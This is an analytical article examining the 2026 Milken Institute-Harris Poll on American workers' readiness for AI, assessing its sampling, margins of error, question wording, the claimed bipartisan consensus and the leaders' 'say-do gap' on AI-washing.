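# The 2026 Milken Institute-Harris Poll on preparing US workers for AI

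## Who ran the poll, whom it asked and how to read it

On May 4, 2026, the Milken Institute, a nonprofit think tank, and The Harris Poll, a polling and market research company, published a survey of Americans' views on artificial intelligence (AI) and work. They released the report, *Bridging the Technology Advancement Gap: A New Consensus for the AI Era*, at the Milken Institute Global Conference in Los Angeles. It was the seventh annual report of the Listening Project, a joint venture in which the two organizations survey business leaders and the general public.

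The press release, Milken Institute-Harris Poll (2026), led with two claims. The first is that Americans of every political leaning agree that AI workforce readiness, the poll's term for how well prepared workers are to use AI or to change jobs because of it, should be above party politics. The second is that business leaders talk about this readiness more than their companies act on it, which Harris and Milken call the say-do gap.

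Economists were still arguing in May about whether AI had cost Americans any jobs. An op-ed that month by a Milken adviser and Harris's chief strategy officer, Kornbluh and Rodney (2026), in *Milken-Harris Poll*, cited evidence on both sides. A Stanford study had found a 16 percent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where AI can do a large share of the tasks. Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI data, also recorded a decline among younger workers in exposed fields, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026), though the two may rest on the same research. But the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the labor market monthly, found its exposure measures flat, within their historical range or following older trends, and unemployment in March was 4.3 percent, roughly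 its level before the pandemic. These findings can both be true, because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the labor force, and companies that stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off have little effect on national averages.

### The people in the samples

Harris polled 2,001 US adults and separately polled 502 business leaders, for a total of 2,503 people. The leaders were all at vice-president level or above in companies with at least $2 billion in revenue. The press release describes the adults as "including" 1,280 workers, though *Live from Milken Global Conference 2026* (thenextbigthink, 2026), a newsletter by two Harris researchers, lists adults, workers and leaders side by side, which reads like three samples. The overlap matters when a finding seems to hold for both workers and Americans in general, because about 64 percent of the adults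 polled are those same workers.

The press release and the newsletter both give the revenue threshold for the leaders' companies as $2 billion. In the transcript of a conference panel, Milken Institute's *Abundance and Disruption* (2026), Harris's chief executive, John Gerzema, describes the leaders as coming from "$200 billion-plus revenue companies", which is a hundred times too high. Either Gerzema or the transcriber made a mistake.

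The leaders and the workers probably have different employers. All the leaders work for very large companies, but the announcement mentions no such limit for the workers, who presumably include people in small firms, schools and hospitals. Differences between the two groups' answers could therefore reflect the size of the employer as well as rank. Many of the 41 percent of workers who reported no AI support from their employer in the past year may work for companies that no one in the leaders' sample runs. Several of the 502 leaders could also work for the same company, so a percentage of leaders is not a percentage of companies. Each leader gave a personal account, and a vice president in one division may not know what the rest of the company does.

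### What Harris and Milken have at stake

Harris belongs to Stagwell, a listed marketing group, and sells advice to chief executives and other decision-makers. The project's web page, The Harris Poll's *The Listening Project*, ends with an invitation to visitors to discuss their strategy with Harris's team, and the newsletter ends with a similar offer to businesses. Stagwell also sells AI products. In October 2026 alone, it announced a portfolio of AI marketing tools and a larger partnership with the data company Palantir, according to headlines collected on a company page by Day (2026).

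Milken's interest is in policy. Dan Carol, a Milken managing director, said in the press release that the institute was developing policy responses for governments, businesses and communities. The institute also planned to publish research that spring on free community college programs for adults who need new skills. The poll tested six policies, including government-funded community college training. Two weeks after the release, Kornbluh and Rodney used the results to argue that business and the public had reached the same conclusion and that Washington lagged behind.

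These interests may have affected which questions Harris and Milken chose and how they framed the results, but nothing here suggests that anyone tampered with the answers. On its project page, The Harris Poll says the 2026 research aimed to find out why urgency about AI "isn't translating to action", which assumes that both the urgency and the inaction exist.

The fifth report in the series, Milken Institute's *Building a Resilient America: The New Consensus for Action*, also contrasted confident leaders with a warier public, but about the US economy in general. It drew on responses from 500 business leaders and 4,000 adults. In the 2026 poll, 68 percent of leaders and 27 percent of workers expected to be better off in five years. Some of that 41-point gap may be the usual difference in outlook between well-paid executives and everyone else, and the poll cannot separate that difference from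 whatever AI adds.

### Random panels and volunteers

The press release does not give field dates, say whether people answered online, by telephone or in some other way, or describe any weighting. The project page and The Harris Poll's summary of the findings also omit these details. Harris presents the full results in a slide deck, with the policy questions starting at slide 27. The press release and the summaries mostly paraphrase the questions.

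Harris does publish such details for other polls. For the February Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll (2026) of 1,999 registered voters, it gave the dates, the mode (online) and the traits used to weight the answers, including political party and ideology. The Listening Project probably ran online as well. It is unclear from the press release whether Harris weighted it by party, which matters because the poll is best known for a finding about party agreement.

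How much these gaps matter depends on how Harris found its respondents. For a probability panel, pollsters draw people at random from the whole population, usually by home address, and only those they invite can join. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often for small rewards, and the pollster selects among them to make the sample resemble the country.

Random recruitment doesn't guarantee a perfect sample, because most people decline the invitation. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reported that, for a survey of 9,750 adults in May and June 2026, 87 percent of the panel members approached had responded. The response rate was 3 percent when it included everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. Pew has to assume that, after adjustment, the 3 percent resemble the other 97 percent. It still has a known starting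 point, because it invited people at random.

Pollsters make this adjustment by weighting responses. If graduates make up half of a sample but only 35 percent of adults, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. In practice, pollsters weight for several traits at once. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from the polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, lists age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote. YouGov's *Policy Support poll results* (2026), from a company that uses an opt-in panel, adds voter registration and party identification.

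Weighting can correct only for the listed characteristics. People who join online survey panels are likely to be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, which could well affect how they feel about AI at work. Standard weights don't remove that difference. The problem is worse for the business leaders. The census provides targets for adults by age and education, but there is no comparable count of vice presidents at companies with $2 billion in revenue, so it is hard to know what a representative sample of them would look like. The announcement also leaves out how Harris found these 502 people and checked their job titles.

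### Margins of error

A margin of error describes the luck of the draw. If a pollster draws *n* people purely at random and a share *p* of them give some answer, the margin at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Over many repeated samples, about 95 percent of the ranges built this way would contain the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, at *p* = 0.5, and pollsters normally quote this widest margin. The first column of margins below shows the formula's results for the poll's groups.

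| Group | People | Margin under simple random sampling | Margin if a quarter wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 2,001 | ±2.2 points | ±2.7 points |
| Workers | 1,280 | ±2.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| Business leaders | 502 | ±4.4 points | ±5.5 points |

The table's last column gives a wider margin of error because real surveys are seldom as precise as the simple formula implies. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, so the result effectively rests on fewer people. Statisticians measure this loss as a design effect, the factor by which the sampling plan and the weights inflate the variance. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey of 1,330 adults, had a design effect of 1.68. Its sample was therefore about as precise as a purely random sample of 790 people, which raises the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. A YouGov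 survey on AI and jobs for CBS News (2026) is closer to the Harris poll in size and date, with 2,064 adults in mid-May. Its margin was 2.7 points, about a quarter wider than the 2.2 the simple formula gives. The last column assumes the same widening for Harris, which is a guess because the press release includes no margin.

The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. In a February 2026 poll of 1,133 adults, AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of 4.0 points overall, but 6.1 for Democrats, 6.4 for Republicans and 9.0 for independents. If Harris's 2,001 adults were divided into three party groups of equal size, each group would have a margin of at least 3.8 points on a question that split its members 50-50. The parties' answers on keeping readiness out of partisan politics are within three points of one another, too close to show which party agrees more.

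Even these margins do not automatically apply to an opt-in sample. The formula depends on everyone in the population having a known chance of selection. Among volunteers that chance is unknown, and for people who never join a panel it is zero. The resulting error is a bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows. A poll of 20,000 volunteers would have a formula margin of 0.7 points but could still be ten points off if volunteers differ from other people on the topic. To calculate a margin for such a poll, a pollster needs a statistical model and must assume that weighting has removed the differences that affect the results.

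Just Capital, a Harris client, has reported uncertainty in two ways. Its *Americans’ Views on Business 2026* (2026) covers an online poll of 1,007 adults that Harris ran in October 2026, and gives a "Bayesian credible interval" of 3.6 points, a range that depends on a statistical model. For a September survey that used a Harris tool to poll 2,000 adults from opt-in panels, Just Capital wrote that no one could calculate a theoretical sampling error. If the Listening Project also used volunteers, the second approach fits it better, and the margins in the table are best read as a lower limit on its uncertainty.

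The choice of respondents and the questions could affect this poll's results more than sampling error could. If the 83 percent figure were five points too high, it would still be a large majority, and no plausible sampling error would close the 41-point gap between leaders and workers.

### Statements to agree with

Many of the results seem to come from questions that ask whether respondents agree with a statement. Survey researchers have long known that this format tends to raise agreement. Some people say yes out of politeness or haste, or because they have no settled view and the statement sounds reasonable. Asking respondents which of two opposing positions is closer to their own reduces this effect.

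The available fragments of wording suggest that the statements were conversational and fairly easy to agree with. MediaPost's *68% Of Workers Are Transitioning To AI 'On Their Own'* quotes leaders agreeing that they "talk a good AI game" in public and employees agreeing that their leadership "barely talks about AI". According to Gerzema, the leaders' statement continued that behind the scenes they were still figuring it out. This item combines two claims, so a leader who agrees with only one has no good answer. Workers agreed that AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates "with the right approach", a condition that gives skeptics little to object to.

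Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, would inflate both of the poll's headline figures: the share of adults who want readiness kept out of party politics and the share of leaders who admit to AI-washing, or overstating how far their company's use of AI has advanced. The thenextbigthink newsletter stresses that Harris questioned the leaders confidentially. This is a point in the poll's favor because it should make admissions easier, but it does not reduce acquiescence. Harris could have tested for acquiescence by showing half of the leaders the reverse statement, that their company's public account of its AI use is accurate, and counting how many agreed.

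## What the poll found on agreement about policy

Of the US adults polled, 83 percent agreed that AI workforce readiness should transcend partisan politics. Agreement was similar among Republicans (82 percent), independents (83 percent), Democrats (85 percent) and business leaders (90 percent). The poll's press release calls this a "historic consensus", and thenextbigthink, which Harris researchers write, describes readiness as "perhaps the most bipartisan issue in the country".

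Both descriptions imply a comparison with earlier years or other issues, but neither the release nor the newsletter includes one. If Harris had asked the same people whether disaster relief or care for veterans should transcend partisan politics, large majorities in every party would probably have agreed too, because few people tell a pollster that they want more partisanship.

### How close the parties are

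To see how much of the three-point difference between Republicans and Democrats could be chance, suppose each party group had 650 people, a little under a third of the sample. The margin of error for the difference between two groups combines the uncertainty of both:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 650 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 650) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points.

The three-point gap is within that margin, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a one-point Republican lead to a seven-point Democratic lead.

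Weighting would widen the range further. In an April poll of 2,596 adults, AP-NORC (2026) gave margins of error of 4.3 points for its 882 Republicans and 3.8 points for its 1,198 Democrats. Even with groups that large, the margin on a gap between 82 and 85 percent would be about 4.3 points. AP-NORC counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, which left only 516 independents. If Harris counted leaners as independents, its two party groups could each have well under 650 people.

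The finding of broad agreement survives all this. A seven-point gap between the parties would still be a small one in American politics.

### Shared goals and disputed means

It is less clear what these people agreed to. A Republican who wants tax credits for training and a Democrat who wants companies to study job losses before they install AI can both say that readiness should be above politics. Each may mean that the other side should stop objecting. Someone who wants the federal government to stay out altogether could also agree.

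In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), the political scientist Donald Stokes distinguished position issues from valence issues. He was criticizing the popular picture of parties moving along a line from left to right in search of votes, which the economist Anthony Downs had turned into a formal model. Stokes argued that this picture fits only position issues, where voters want the government to do different things, such as raise the minimum wage or leave it alone, and parties have to choose where to stand. On a valence issue, nearly all voters want the same condition, such as prosperity or honest government, and each party tries to persuade them that it will deliver it. Corruption was one of Stokes's examples of a valence issue. Republicans campaigned against it in 1952, but the two parties couldn't be placed at different points on a line because neither stood for more corruption.

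Valence issues can be bitterly partisan. Both parties can promise a workforce that is ready for AI and accuse each other of failing to provide one. Scholars now often use "valence" to mean a party's reputation for competence, integrity and unity, and Magyar, Wagner and Zur argue in *Party strategies* that this reputation and a party's policy positions can complement each other. Voters who share a goal may therefore still disagree about which party to trust with it, and the 83 percent figure doesn't measure that disagreement.

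Another of the poll's questions comes closer to a position issue. About 80 percent of Americans said the government should start preparing workforce transition programs now. (The newsletter gives 81 percent and the later article by Kornbluh and Rodney gives 80.) Some people oppose new government programs on principle, so agreement here is more informative. If 83 percent agreed that readiness should transcend politics and 80 percent wanted the government to start now, at least 63 percent must have agreed with both statements. So at most about 20 percent of adults could have meant "keep Washington out" when they agreed with the first.

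"Transition programs" could mean anything from a job-search website to two years of paid study. The release and the newsletter give no party breakdown for this question, and overall support of 80 percent is possible even with a large gap between parties. For example, if three party groups were equal in size, support of 95, 85 and 60 percent would average 80 percent.

Among business leaders, 88 percent agreed that individual companies cannot solve AI workforce readiness alone and that it requires a coordinated national response. These are two separate claims, and a leader might accept that companies need help but prefer to get it from states or industry groups. Respondents might also have understood "national response" differently, some as an act of Congress and others as a voluntary pact among large employers. Agreeing with the statement doesn't commit a company to anything, and it shifts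 some of the responsibility to others.

### The six policies

The best evidence of agreement about means comes from the six policies that Harris tested by name:

- **Government-funded community college training** for workers who need new skills.
- **Tax incentives**, which the newsletter does not describe further. They are presumably for employers that train or keep workers.
- **Wage insurance**, which pays part of the lost earnings when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.
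- **Portable benefits**, such as health cover or retirement savings that stay with workers when they change jobs.
- **Advance notice requirements**, which oblige employers to warn workers before AI-related workforce changes.
- **Mandatory AI workforce impact assessments**, which oblige a company to study how a planned use of AI will affect its jobs.

At least 57 percent of workers and between 82 and 88 percent of leaders supported each of the six policies. Neither the newsletter nor the press release gives figures for each policy, so readers cannot tell which one had the least support among workers. This would be useful to know because notice and impact assessments put duties on companies, while community college training and tax incentives mostly cost the Treasury money, and American parties have long disagreed about both kinds of measure. The 43 percent of workers who did not support the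 least popular policy may be mostly opponents or mostly people with no opinion.

Leaders supported the policies much more than workers did. The policy that 57 percent of workers supported had the support of at least 82 percent of leaders, a gap of at least 25 points. This is surprising because two of the six policies would regulate the leaders' own companies. Perhaps leaders have thought more about AI and fewer of them are undecided. Very large companies can also absorb the cost of new paperwork more easily than small competitors can. Or the leaders may have tended to agree with whatever the poll put to them, since 80 to 90 percent of them agreed with many of its statements. Far fewer leaders said their companies were taking part in these policies, between 21 and 45 percent depending on the policy.

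The Harris Poll writes in its summary that support for protective measures and coordinated investment "holds across party lines", but it gives no party figures for any policy. The total for workers doesn't show how support divides by party. For example, the three invented party splits in the table below each give 57 percent overall if the three groups are the same size.

| Invented example | One party | Independents | Other party | All workers |
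|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties nearly identical | 58% | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| Majority in every group | 63% | 57% | 51% | 57% |
| Parties far apart | 75% | 57% | 39% | 57% |

In the last example, three-quarters of one party back the policy and about six in ten members of the other do not. A senator from the second party would have good reason to vote against it. If Harris means that every policy had majority support in every party, the last example is ruled out, but the middle one, with a 12-point gap between the parties, is still possible. The 83 percent figure cannot resolve this, because it comes from a different question and covers all adults, not only workers.

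Support for each policy also doesn't imply support for a package of them. If 57 percent of workers like one policy and 57 percent like another, as few as 14 percent might like both. The actual overlap is surely much larger, because people who favor one kind of help usually favor others. Still, legislators tend to combine policies in one bill, and most workers could easily dislike something in a bill that combined all six.

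The policy results are still informative. Workers and leaders backed specific measures, some of which would constrain employers. The measures also differ enough that a single appealing phrase is unlikely to explain their shared popularity. The worker figures hint that respondents distinguished between the policies. If workers had simply said yes to everything, support for the least popular policy should have been closer to 83 percent than to 57. That 57 percent is still a majority after allowing for sampling error, since subtracting the wider margin for the 1,280 workers, 3.4 points, leaves almost 54 percent.

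These results are better evidence for a policy agenda than the finding about partisan politics, though the press release gives them less attention. They still show only support for policies by name. "Advance notice" could mean two weeks or six months, and wage insurance could replace a tenth of lost earnings or most of them. Parties usually fight over such details. A worker who likes all six policies also may not care enough about any of them to change a vote. The newsletter's claim that "the political will exists" depends on how strongly workers care, but it reports no measure of this. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), from a group that combines opinion research with policy design, reports growing anxiety about economic displacement but "no consensus about the policies" that an AI economy needs.

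### What workers would accept

Harris also asked workers what they would do themselves. Most of them expected little help: 64 percent said that if they lost their job to AI they would be on their own, and 66 percent of the leaders agreed with them. The newsletter then lists what workers would be prepared to do:

| Response | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Enroll in a government-sponsored AI retraining program after losing their job | About two-thirds |
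| Switch to a completely different industry | 39% |
| Accept a lower-paying job if wage insurance covered the gap | 34% |
| Take a job with less prestige or status | 25% |

Harris's researchers conclude from these answers that workers are "willing to move". That is true of retraining, but each of the other three steps appealed to well under half of workers, and support fell as the steps involved a real loss. If workers could tick as many options as they liked, leaving one blank may not mean they would refuse it. But the figures fit a simpler reading, that most workers would take a course and hope to return to something like their old pay, field and standing.

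At least 57 percent of workers support wage insurance as a policy, while 34 percent would take a lower-paying job with its help. So at least 23 percent support it without saying they would take such a job. These answers are consistent, since people often want a safety net they hope never to use, but they make support for the policy a poor guide to how many people would use it. The question may also have made the policy sound more generous than it is, because "covered the gap" sounds like full replacement of the lost pay, and wage insurance typically replaces only part of it.

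Willingness varied by age. Gen Z, the youngest workers, were the most willing to take a pay cut, at 42 percent, and younger workers were also more open to a job with less status. Among Gen X, born roughly between 1965 and 1980, 57 percent said they would take part in training only if they had a guaranteed income during it. If about 400 of the 1,280 workers belong to Gen X, that figure has a margin of error of at least 5 points, so the true share may be only slightly more than half. The newsletter attributes their caution to having lived through the dot-com crash, the financial crisis and the decline of manufacturing. A simpler explanation is that many people in their late forties and fifties have mortgages and children and cannot go months without pay.

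This condition would make free community college, the most popular option, more expensive to provide. A worker with a family may lose far more in wages than they save in tuition during a year of study, so a government acting on the Gen X answers would have to pay for living costs as well as teaching. The two-thirds who said they would enroll may have pictured a program like that or evening classes.

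### The argument in *Fortune*

In the business magazine *Fortune* on May 20, Kornbluh and Rodney used the poll to argue for federal action. They began with politicians who were already responding to other worries about AI. President Trump was reportedly considering a government review of AI models before release, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had backed a bill to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. They wrote that Washington had not delivered on jobs, "the issue that matters most". The published results don't establish that ranking, because neither the release nor the newsletter reports a question comparing jobs with safety, electricity bills or any other concern.

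Kornbluh and Rodney's article also overstates some of the findings. In a passage about Americans in general, they write that 68 percent feel they are navigating the AI transition "entirely alone". The finding is about workers, and both the newsletter and MediaPost give the wording as "largely" on their own. The article also reports that 69 percent believe AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates, but omits the condition "with the right approach". According to the Milken Institute transcript, Gerzema had stressed that condition on stage in Los Angeles, saying "but only with the right approach", and added that nobody yet knows what that approach is.

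Kornbluh and Rodney cite the 69 percent as evidence that the workers polled do not want to stop the technology. This may well be true, but it doesn't follow from that figure. A worker can believe that AI could create opportunities if handled well, doubt that it will be, and want it slowed down.

They also write that workers want help with the transition, "not a check to sit it out". None of the six policies is an unconditional payment, so support for them doesn't show that workers would reject one. Wage insurance is itself a payment, and most Gen X workers asked for an income while they train. Northeastern Global News' *Americans and Canadians agree more AI training is critical* offers better support for the claim. It describes a multiyear study in which retraining was far more popular, across party lines, than the other proposed responses to AI job loss.

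The article's list of what workers support also differs from the newsletter's. It includes wage insurance, community college and notice of layoffs, but it adds public-private partnerships, which are not among the six policies, and omits impact assessments, which are among the more demanding items for employers. Kornbluh and Rodney offer their list as examples, so the omission isn't an error, but the list would give *Fortune* readers the impression of an agenda friendlier to business than the one Harris tested.

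Most of the article's policy argument doesn't depend on the poll. Kornbluh and Rodney say that social insurance makes up two-thirds of the federal budget and is designed around a worker who spends 40 years with one employer, with short interruptions when a factory closes for retooling. Gig workers, contractors and people who need long retraining get little from it. They also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that the US taxes labor more heavily than capital. A company can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine even when the machine is barely more productive. If AI moves more of national income from wages to profits, the government also loses revenue it needs for transition programs.

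This is a serious argument, and it could be right whatever the public thinks. The poll supports one part of it fairly directly, since portable benefits would help people who change employers often. But it offers no such support for the tax argument, because neither the newsletter nor the release reports a question about shifting taxes from labor to capital. The "tax incentives" among the six policies could easily lower a company's tax bill. A worker or a vice president could favor every program on the list and still oppose the tax that Kornbluh and Rodney would use to pay for them.

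## What the poll found about employers' words and actions

The poll's other headline claim, which Harris and Milken make in the Milken Institute-Harris Poll press release, is that there is a "widening gap" between what employers say about AI readiness and what they do. Harris and Milken treat three different comparisons as one gap.

| Subject | What leaders said | What Harris and Milken compare it with |
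|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 82–88% personally support each of the six policies | 21–45% say their company takes part |
| Help for workers | 87% call AI workforce readiness a top-three business priority | 41% of workers say they had no AI support from their employer in the past year |
| Public image | 85% feel pressure to appear further along with AI than they are | 80% say their company talks a good game but is still figuring AI out; 81% say most companies in their industry would be caught AI-washing if investigated |

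A company could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might train all its staff but exaggerate its use of AI to investors and take no part in any of the six policies.

### Policies that leaders support and companies don't join

At least 82 percent of leaders supported each policy, but at most 45 percent said their company took part in it. The gap is therefore at least 37 points for every policy and could be as large as 67 points for one. Leaders' tendency to agree with statements may have inflated their support, but even if true support were 20 points lower, it would still exceed participation on every policy.

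It is less clear that anyone has broken a promise. Harris asked leaders what they personally support, and a vice president of logistics who likes portable benefits usually can't introduce them. The company may never have taken a public position on them. Harris's researchers partly acknowledge this in thenextbigthink, where they call the conviction individual and the inaction institutional. The comparison is between senior employees' private opinions and their employers' conduct, and the two probably differ on many subjects in any large organization.

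Participation is also hard to interpret because several of the policies depend on government, and a company can't take part in a public program that doesn't exist. The table below lists what a company could do under each policy without a new law.

| Policy | What a company could do now |
|---|---|
| Community college training | Pay for courses or give workers time off to attend, but not make tuition free for the public |
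| Tax incentives | Claim any that already exist |
| Wage insurance | Protect the pay of staff it moves to lower-paid jobs, but not easily that of people who leave for other employers |
| Portable benefits | Pay into accounts that workers own, though the next employer may not do the same |
| Advance notice | Warn workers before AI-related changes |
| Impact assessments | Study the effect on jobs before introducing AI |

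The newsletter gives participation as a range and does not match the figures to policies, so the 21 percent figure is hard to interpret. Companies can give advance notice or study the effects on jobs whenever they like, so low participation in either would count against them, and 21 percent for advance notice would be a serious criticism. Low participation in wage insurance would be weak evidence of unwillingness to act, because there may have been no program to join.

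The same problem could mean that companies do less than the poll suggests. At least 21 percent of leaders said their company took part in each policy, including mandatory impact assessments, but a company can't take part in mandatory assessments where no law requires them. Some leaders may have counted a voluntary version, a pilot project or a trade group's campaign. Some may also have counted the notice of mass layoffs that federal law already requires from large employers, whatever the cause.

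The figures also don't show how many leaders work for companies that take part in none of the policies. It could be as many as 55 percent if the same companies take part in everything, or almost none if different companies chose different policies. The press release says that only "a small minority" of companies are actively implementing policies. That fits the 21 percent figure but not the 45 percent one, and "implementing" is stronger than the newsletter's "participating".

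The policy comparison shows that most of these leaders support measures that, by their own account, their companies have not joined. This is useful to anyone trying to build a coalition for the policies, but it isn't evidence of hypocrisy.

### A top priority and little training

The comparison about help for workers comes closer to testing employers' words against their actions, because a company that calls readiness a priority ought to be preparing its workers. But the leaders and workers polled probably have different employers, in which case their answers don't show whether the companies that call readiness a priority are preparing their own workers.

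Suppose 30 percent of workers have employers as large as the leaders', and only 20 percent of those workers had no AI support. If 50 percent of all other workers had none, the overall figure would still be 41 percent, and the leaders' companies would be doing much better than it suggests. But the overall figure could also be 41 percent if the leaders' companies were doing no better than others.

Some very large companies do offer training. The newsletter mentions Walmart's commitment to train all 2.1 million of its employees in AI. According to the Milken Institute transcript, Lisa Gevelber, who runs Google's training program Grow with Google, said on a conference panel that Walmart, Verizon, Deloitte and Colgate-Palmolive were offering Google's AI certificate to their employees. Gevelber has an interest in promoting the certificate, and offering it to employees doesn't mean they have been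 trained. A cashier who never heard about the course might well tell Harris that the employer had provided nothing.

The 87 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the published summaries don't say how Harris asked the question. If leaders had to pick three priorities from a long list, 87 percent choosing readiness would be extraordinary. But if Harris only asked whether readiness was a top-three priority, leaders could agree without ruling out anything else, and the same leader might have said yes about cybersecurity, costs, growth and several other things.

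Another Harris survey published on the same day shows how much the wording of a priority question matters. Harris surveyed 900 chief executives worldwide for Dataiku, which sells AI software. In Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026), 78 percent of the US chief executives ranked AI strategy as a top or high priority, but only one in three called it their single highest priority. Preparing workers for AI is unlikely to rank higher in large companies than AI strategy itself. The two samples differ, but the comparison is a reason not to read much into the 87 percent figure.

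The workers' answers are also open to some doubt. Harris's researchers stress that 41 percent received "zero" support, rather than too little, but MediaPost reported the same result as "no meaningful AI support". If the question included the word "meaningful", a worker who had sat through a poor half-hour webinar could have chosen that answer. Some workers, such as roofers, may not need AI support yet, so an employer that offers them none is not necessarily neglecting them.

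The less publicized figures on the kinds of support are more informative:

| Support from the employer in the past 12 months | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Access to AI tools to experiment with | 32% |
| Formal training | 22% |
| Transparent communication about how AI will affect their role | 16% |
| None | 41% |

The percentages add up to more than 100, so some workers received more than one kind of support. If 59 percent had some support and 22 percent had formal training, at least 37 percent had support that did not include formal training. 78 percent had no formal training, and 84 percent had no clear explanation of what AI would mean for their role. These figures are stronger evidence than the 41 percent who reported no support, because they don't depend on where a worker draws the line between poor support and none.

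Support also varied with age. Among Gen X and baby boomer workers, born between 1946 and 1980, 58 percent reported no support. If these two generations make up about 40 percent of the workers, about 30 percent of younger workers reported none. Employers may be favoring younger staff, or older workers may more often have jobs that use little AI or be less likely to think of access to a chatbot as support. The poll can't separate these explanations, which would call for different remedies.

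The evidence on communication is better because both employees and leaders reported a problem. MediaPost reports that 61 percent of employees agreed that their leadership "barely talks about AI." The newsletter reports that leaders found it difficult to be fully transparent about AI's possible effect on jobs, but it doesn't give a number. When John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, presented the 61 percent figure on stage, he described it as the share of employees whose leaders had not talked to them about AI in the last 12 months. That is a much stronger claim, since a manager who mentioned AI once at a staff meeting would fit the first description but not the second.

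Nearly a third of leaders also said they were investing significantly more in AI systems than in preparing workers to use them. This may be an admission of neglect, as the newsletter presents it, but computing is expensive and training is often cheap. A company could spend $100 million on AI systems and $20 million on courses and still train everyone. The newsletter quotes an Nvidia executive who said that computing for one team cost far more than its employees. The share of staff trained would be a better measure of effort than the ratio of the two budgets.

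The poll found that by the spring of 2026, few American workers had received formal AI training or a clear account of their prospects from their employers. That is a problem regardless of what executives have promised. However, the poll does not show that the companies calling AI readiness a priority are the ones failing to prepare their workers.

### What leaders admitted about AI-washing

Harris's researchers write in thenextbigthink that eight in ten leaders admit that the AI revolution their companies champion in public is "mostly theater". The poll's questions on public image don't support this claim, as far as the published accounts show their wording.

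The 85 percent who feel pressure to appear further along with AI have not said that they exaggerate their progress. An executive could feel this pressure every quarter and still describe the company's progress accurately. Gerzema suggested that some of the pressure comes from Wall Street.

Eighty-one percent of leaders agreed that most companies in their industry would be caught AI-washing if someone investigated. This can suggest that the practice is common, but it can't show how many of the respondents engage in it. If six of the ten companies in an industry exaggerate, leaders at all ten could truthfully agree with the statement. Leaders may also be wrong about their competitors, because they see those companies' advertising but not their internal systems. People are often readier to suspect others of bad behavior than to admit it themselves, which is one reason pollsters sometimes ask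 about other people when a subject is sensitive.

The 80 percent figure is the closest to an admission because it is about the leaders' own companies. But in 2026 a company could use AI widely and still be working out how to use it. Businesses ordinarily sound more confident in public than they are in private, which is far from theater.

Speakers at the conference used "AI-washing" to mean different things. The panel's moderator, Gadi Schwartz, gave the example of "AI-powered" bug spraying that turns out to be a man going around a house with a sprayer. Tallis Gomes, who runs a Brazilian company that sells business education and AI software, agreed that AI-washing was common but described companies that use real AI without changing how they work. He compared them to factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors, kept the old layout and waited decades for a gain in productivity.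 Schwartz's example involves a false claim, while the companies Gomes described may only be slow to change. If the 502 leaders also differed over what the term meant, some of the 81 percent were accusing their competitors of little more than slow progress.

An earlier Dataiku survey, *The High-Stakes Reality of Leading With AI*, took a more direct approach by asking 500 chief executives worldwide about their own companies' AI projects. They suspected that about 35 percent of the projects were more about optics than outcomes. That is a large share, but it implies that they thought most of the projects were real.

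Harris's researchers also report that C-suite executives were more likely than vice presidents to make these admissions, and conclude that people become more honest as they rise in a company. But top executives may also know more about their company's public claims, since they make those claims to investors. The difference could also be due to chance. The newsletter does not give its size, but if 150 of the 502 leaders were in the C-suite, a gap of less than about 8 points would be within the margin of error.

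Even so, the overlap between the answers is striking. Since 80 percent agreed about their own company and 81 percent about their industry, at least 61 percent must have agreed with both statements. Some of that reflects people's tendency to agree with survey statements, but executives have little reason to invent an unflattering account of their own business. It seems safe to say that exaggeration about AI is common in large companies and that most of their senior people feel pressure to join in. The poll does not show how many companies have made false claims.

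The poll also doesn't connect any of this to how workers are treated. In the press release, Harris and Milken write that the say-do gap leaves workers feeling alone in navigating the transition. *The 2026 Milken Institute–Harris Poll Listening Project* (2026), The Harris Poll's summary of the findings, describes workers as "bearing the cost of that gap". To show this, Harris would have to compare workers at companies that exaggerate with those at companies that don't, because workers might feel just as alone at a company that describes its AI accurately but offers no training.

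### Optimism, fear and job losses

A difference in optimism underlies all three comparisons. Sixty-eight percent of leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27 percent of workers. Kornbluh and Rodney take this 41-point gap as a sign that workers are carrying the risk of AI while there is no national plan.

The project's earlier results make that reading doubtful. In the 2024 edition, 81 percent of business leaders and 40 percent of Americans thought the US economy was strong, according to the Milken Institute summary. That is also a gap of 41 points, on a question unrelated to AI. The slides for that edition, Milken Institute (2024), compare how optimistic the two groups were about the future on six subjects, including their own lives, their community and America. The gaps ranged from 19 to 45 points. Business leaders were therefore already far more optimistic than the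 public before the project turned to AI and jobs. These questions differ from the 2026 one, though, so the numbers don't show how much of the new gap is due to AI.

The newsletter's description of leaders seeing opportunity and workers seeing "a cliff" may also overstate workers' pessimism. The 73 percent of workers who did not say they expected to be better off presumably include many who expected no change or weren't sure.

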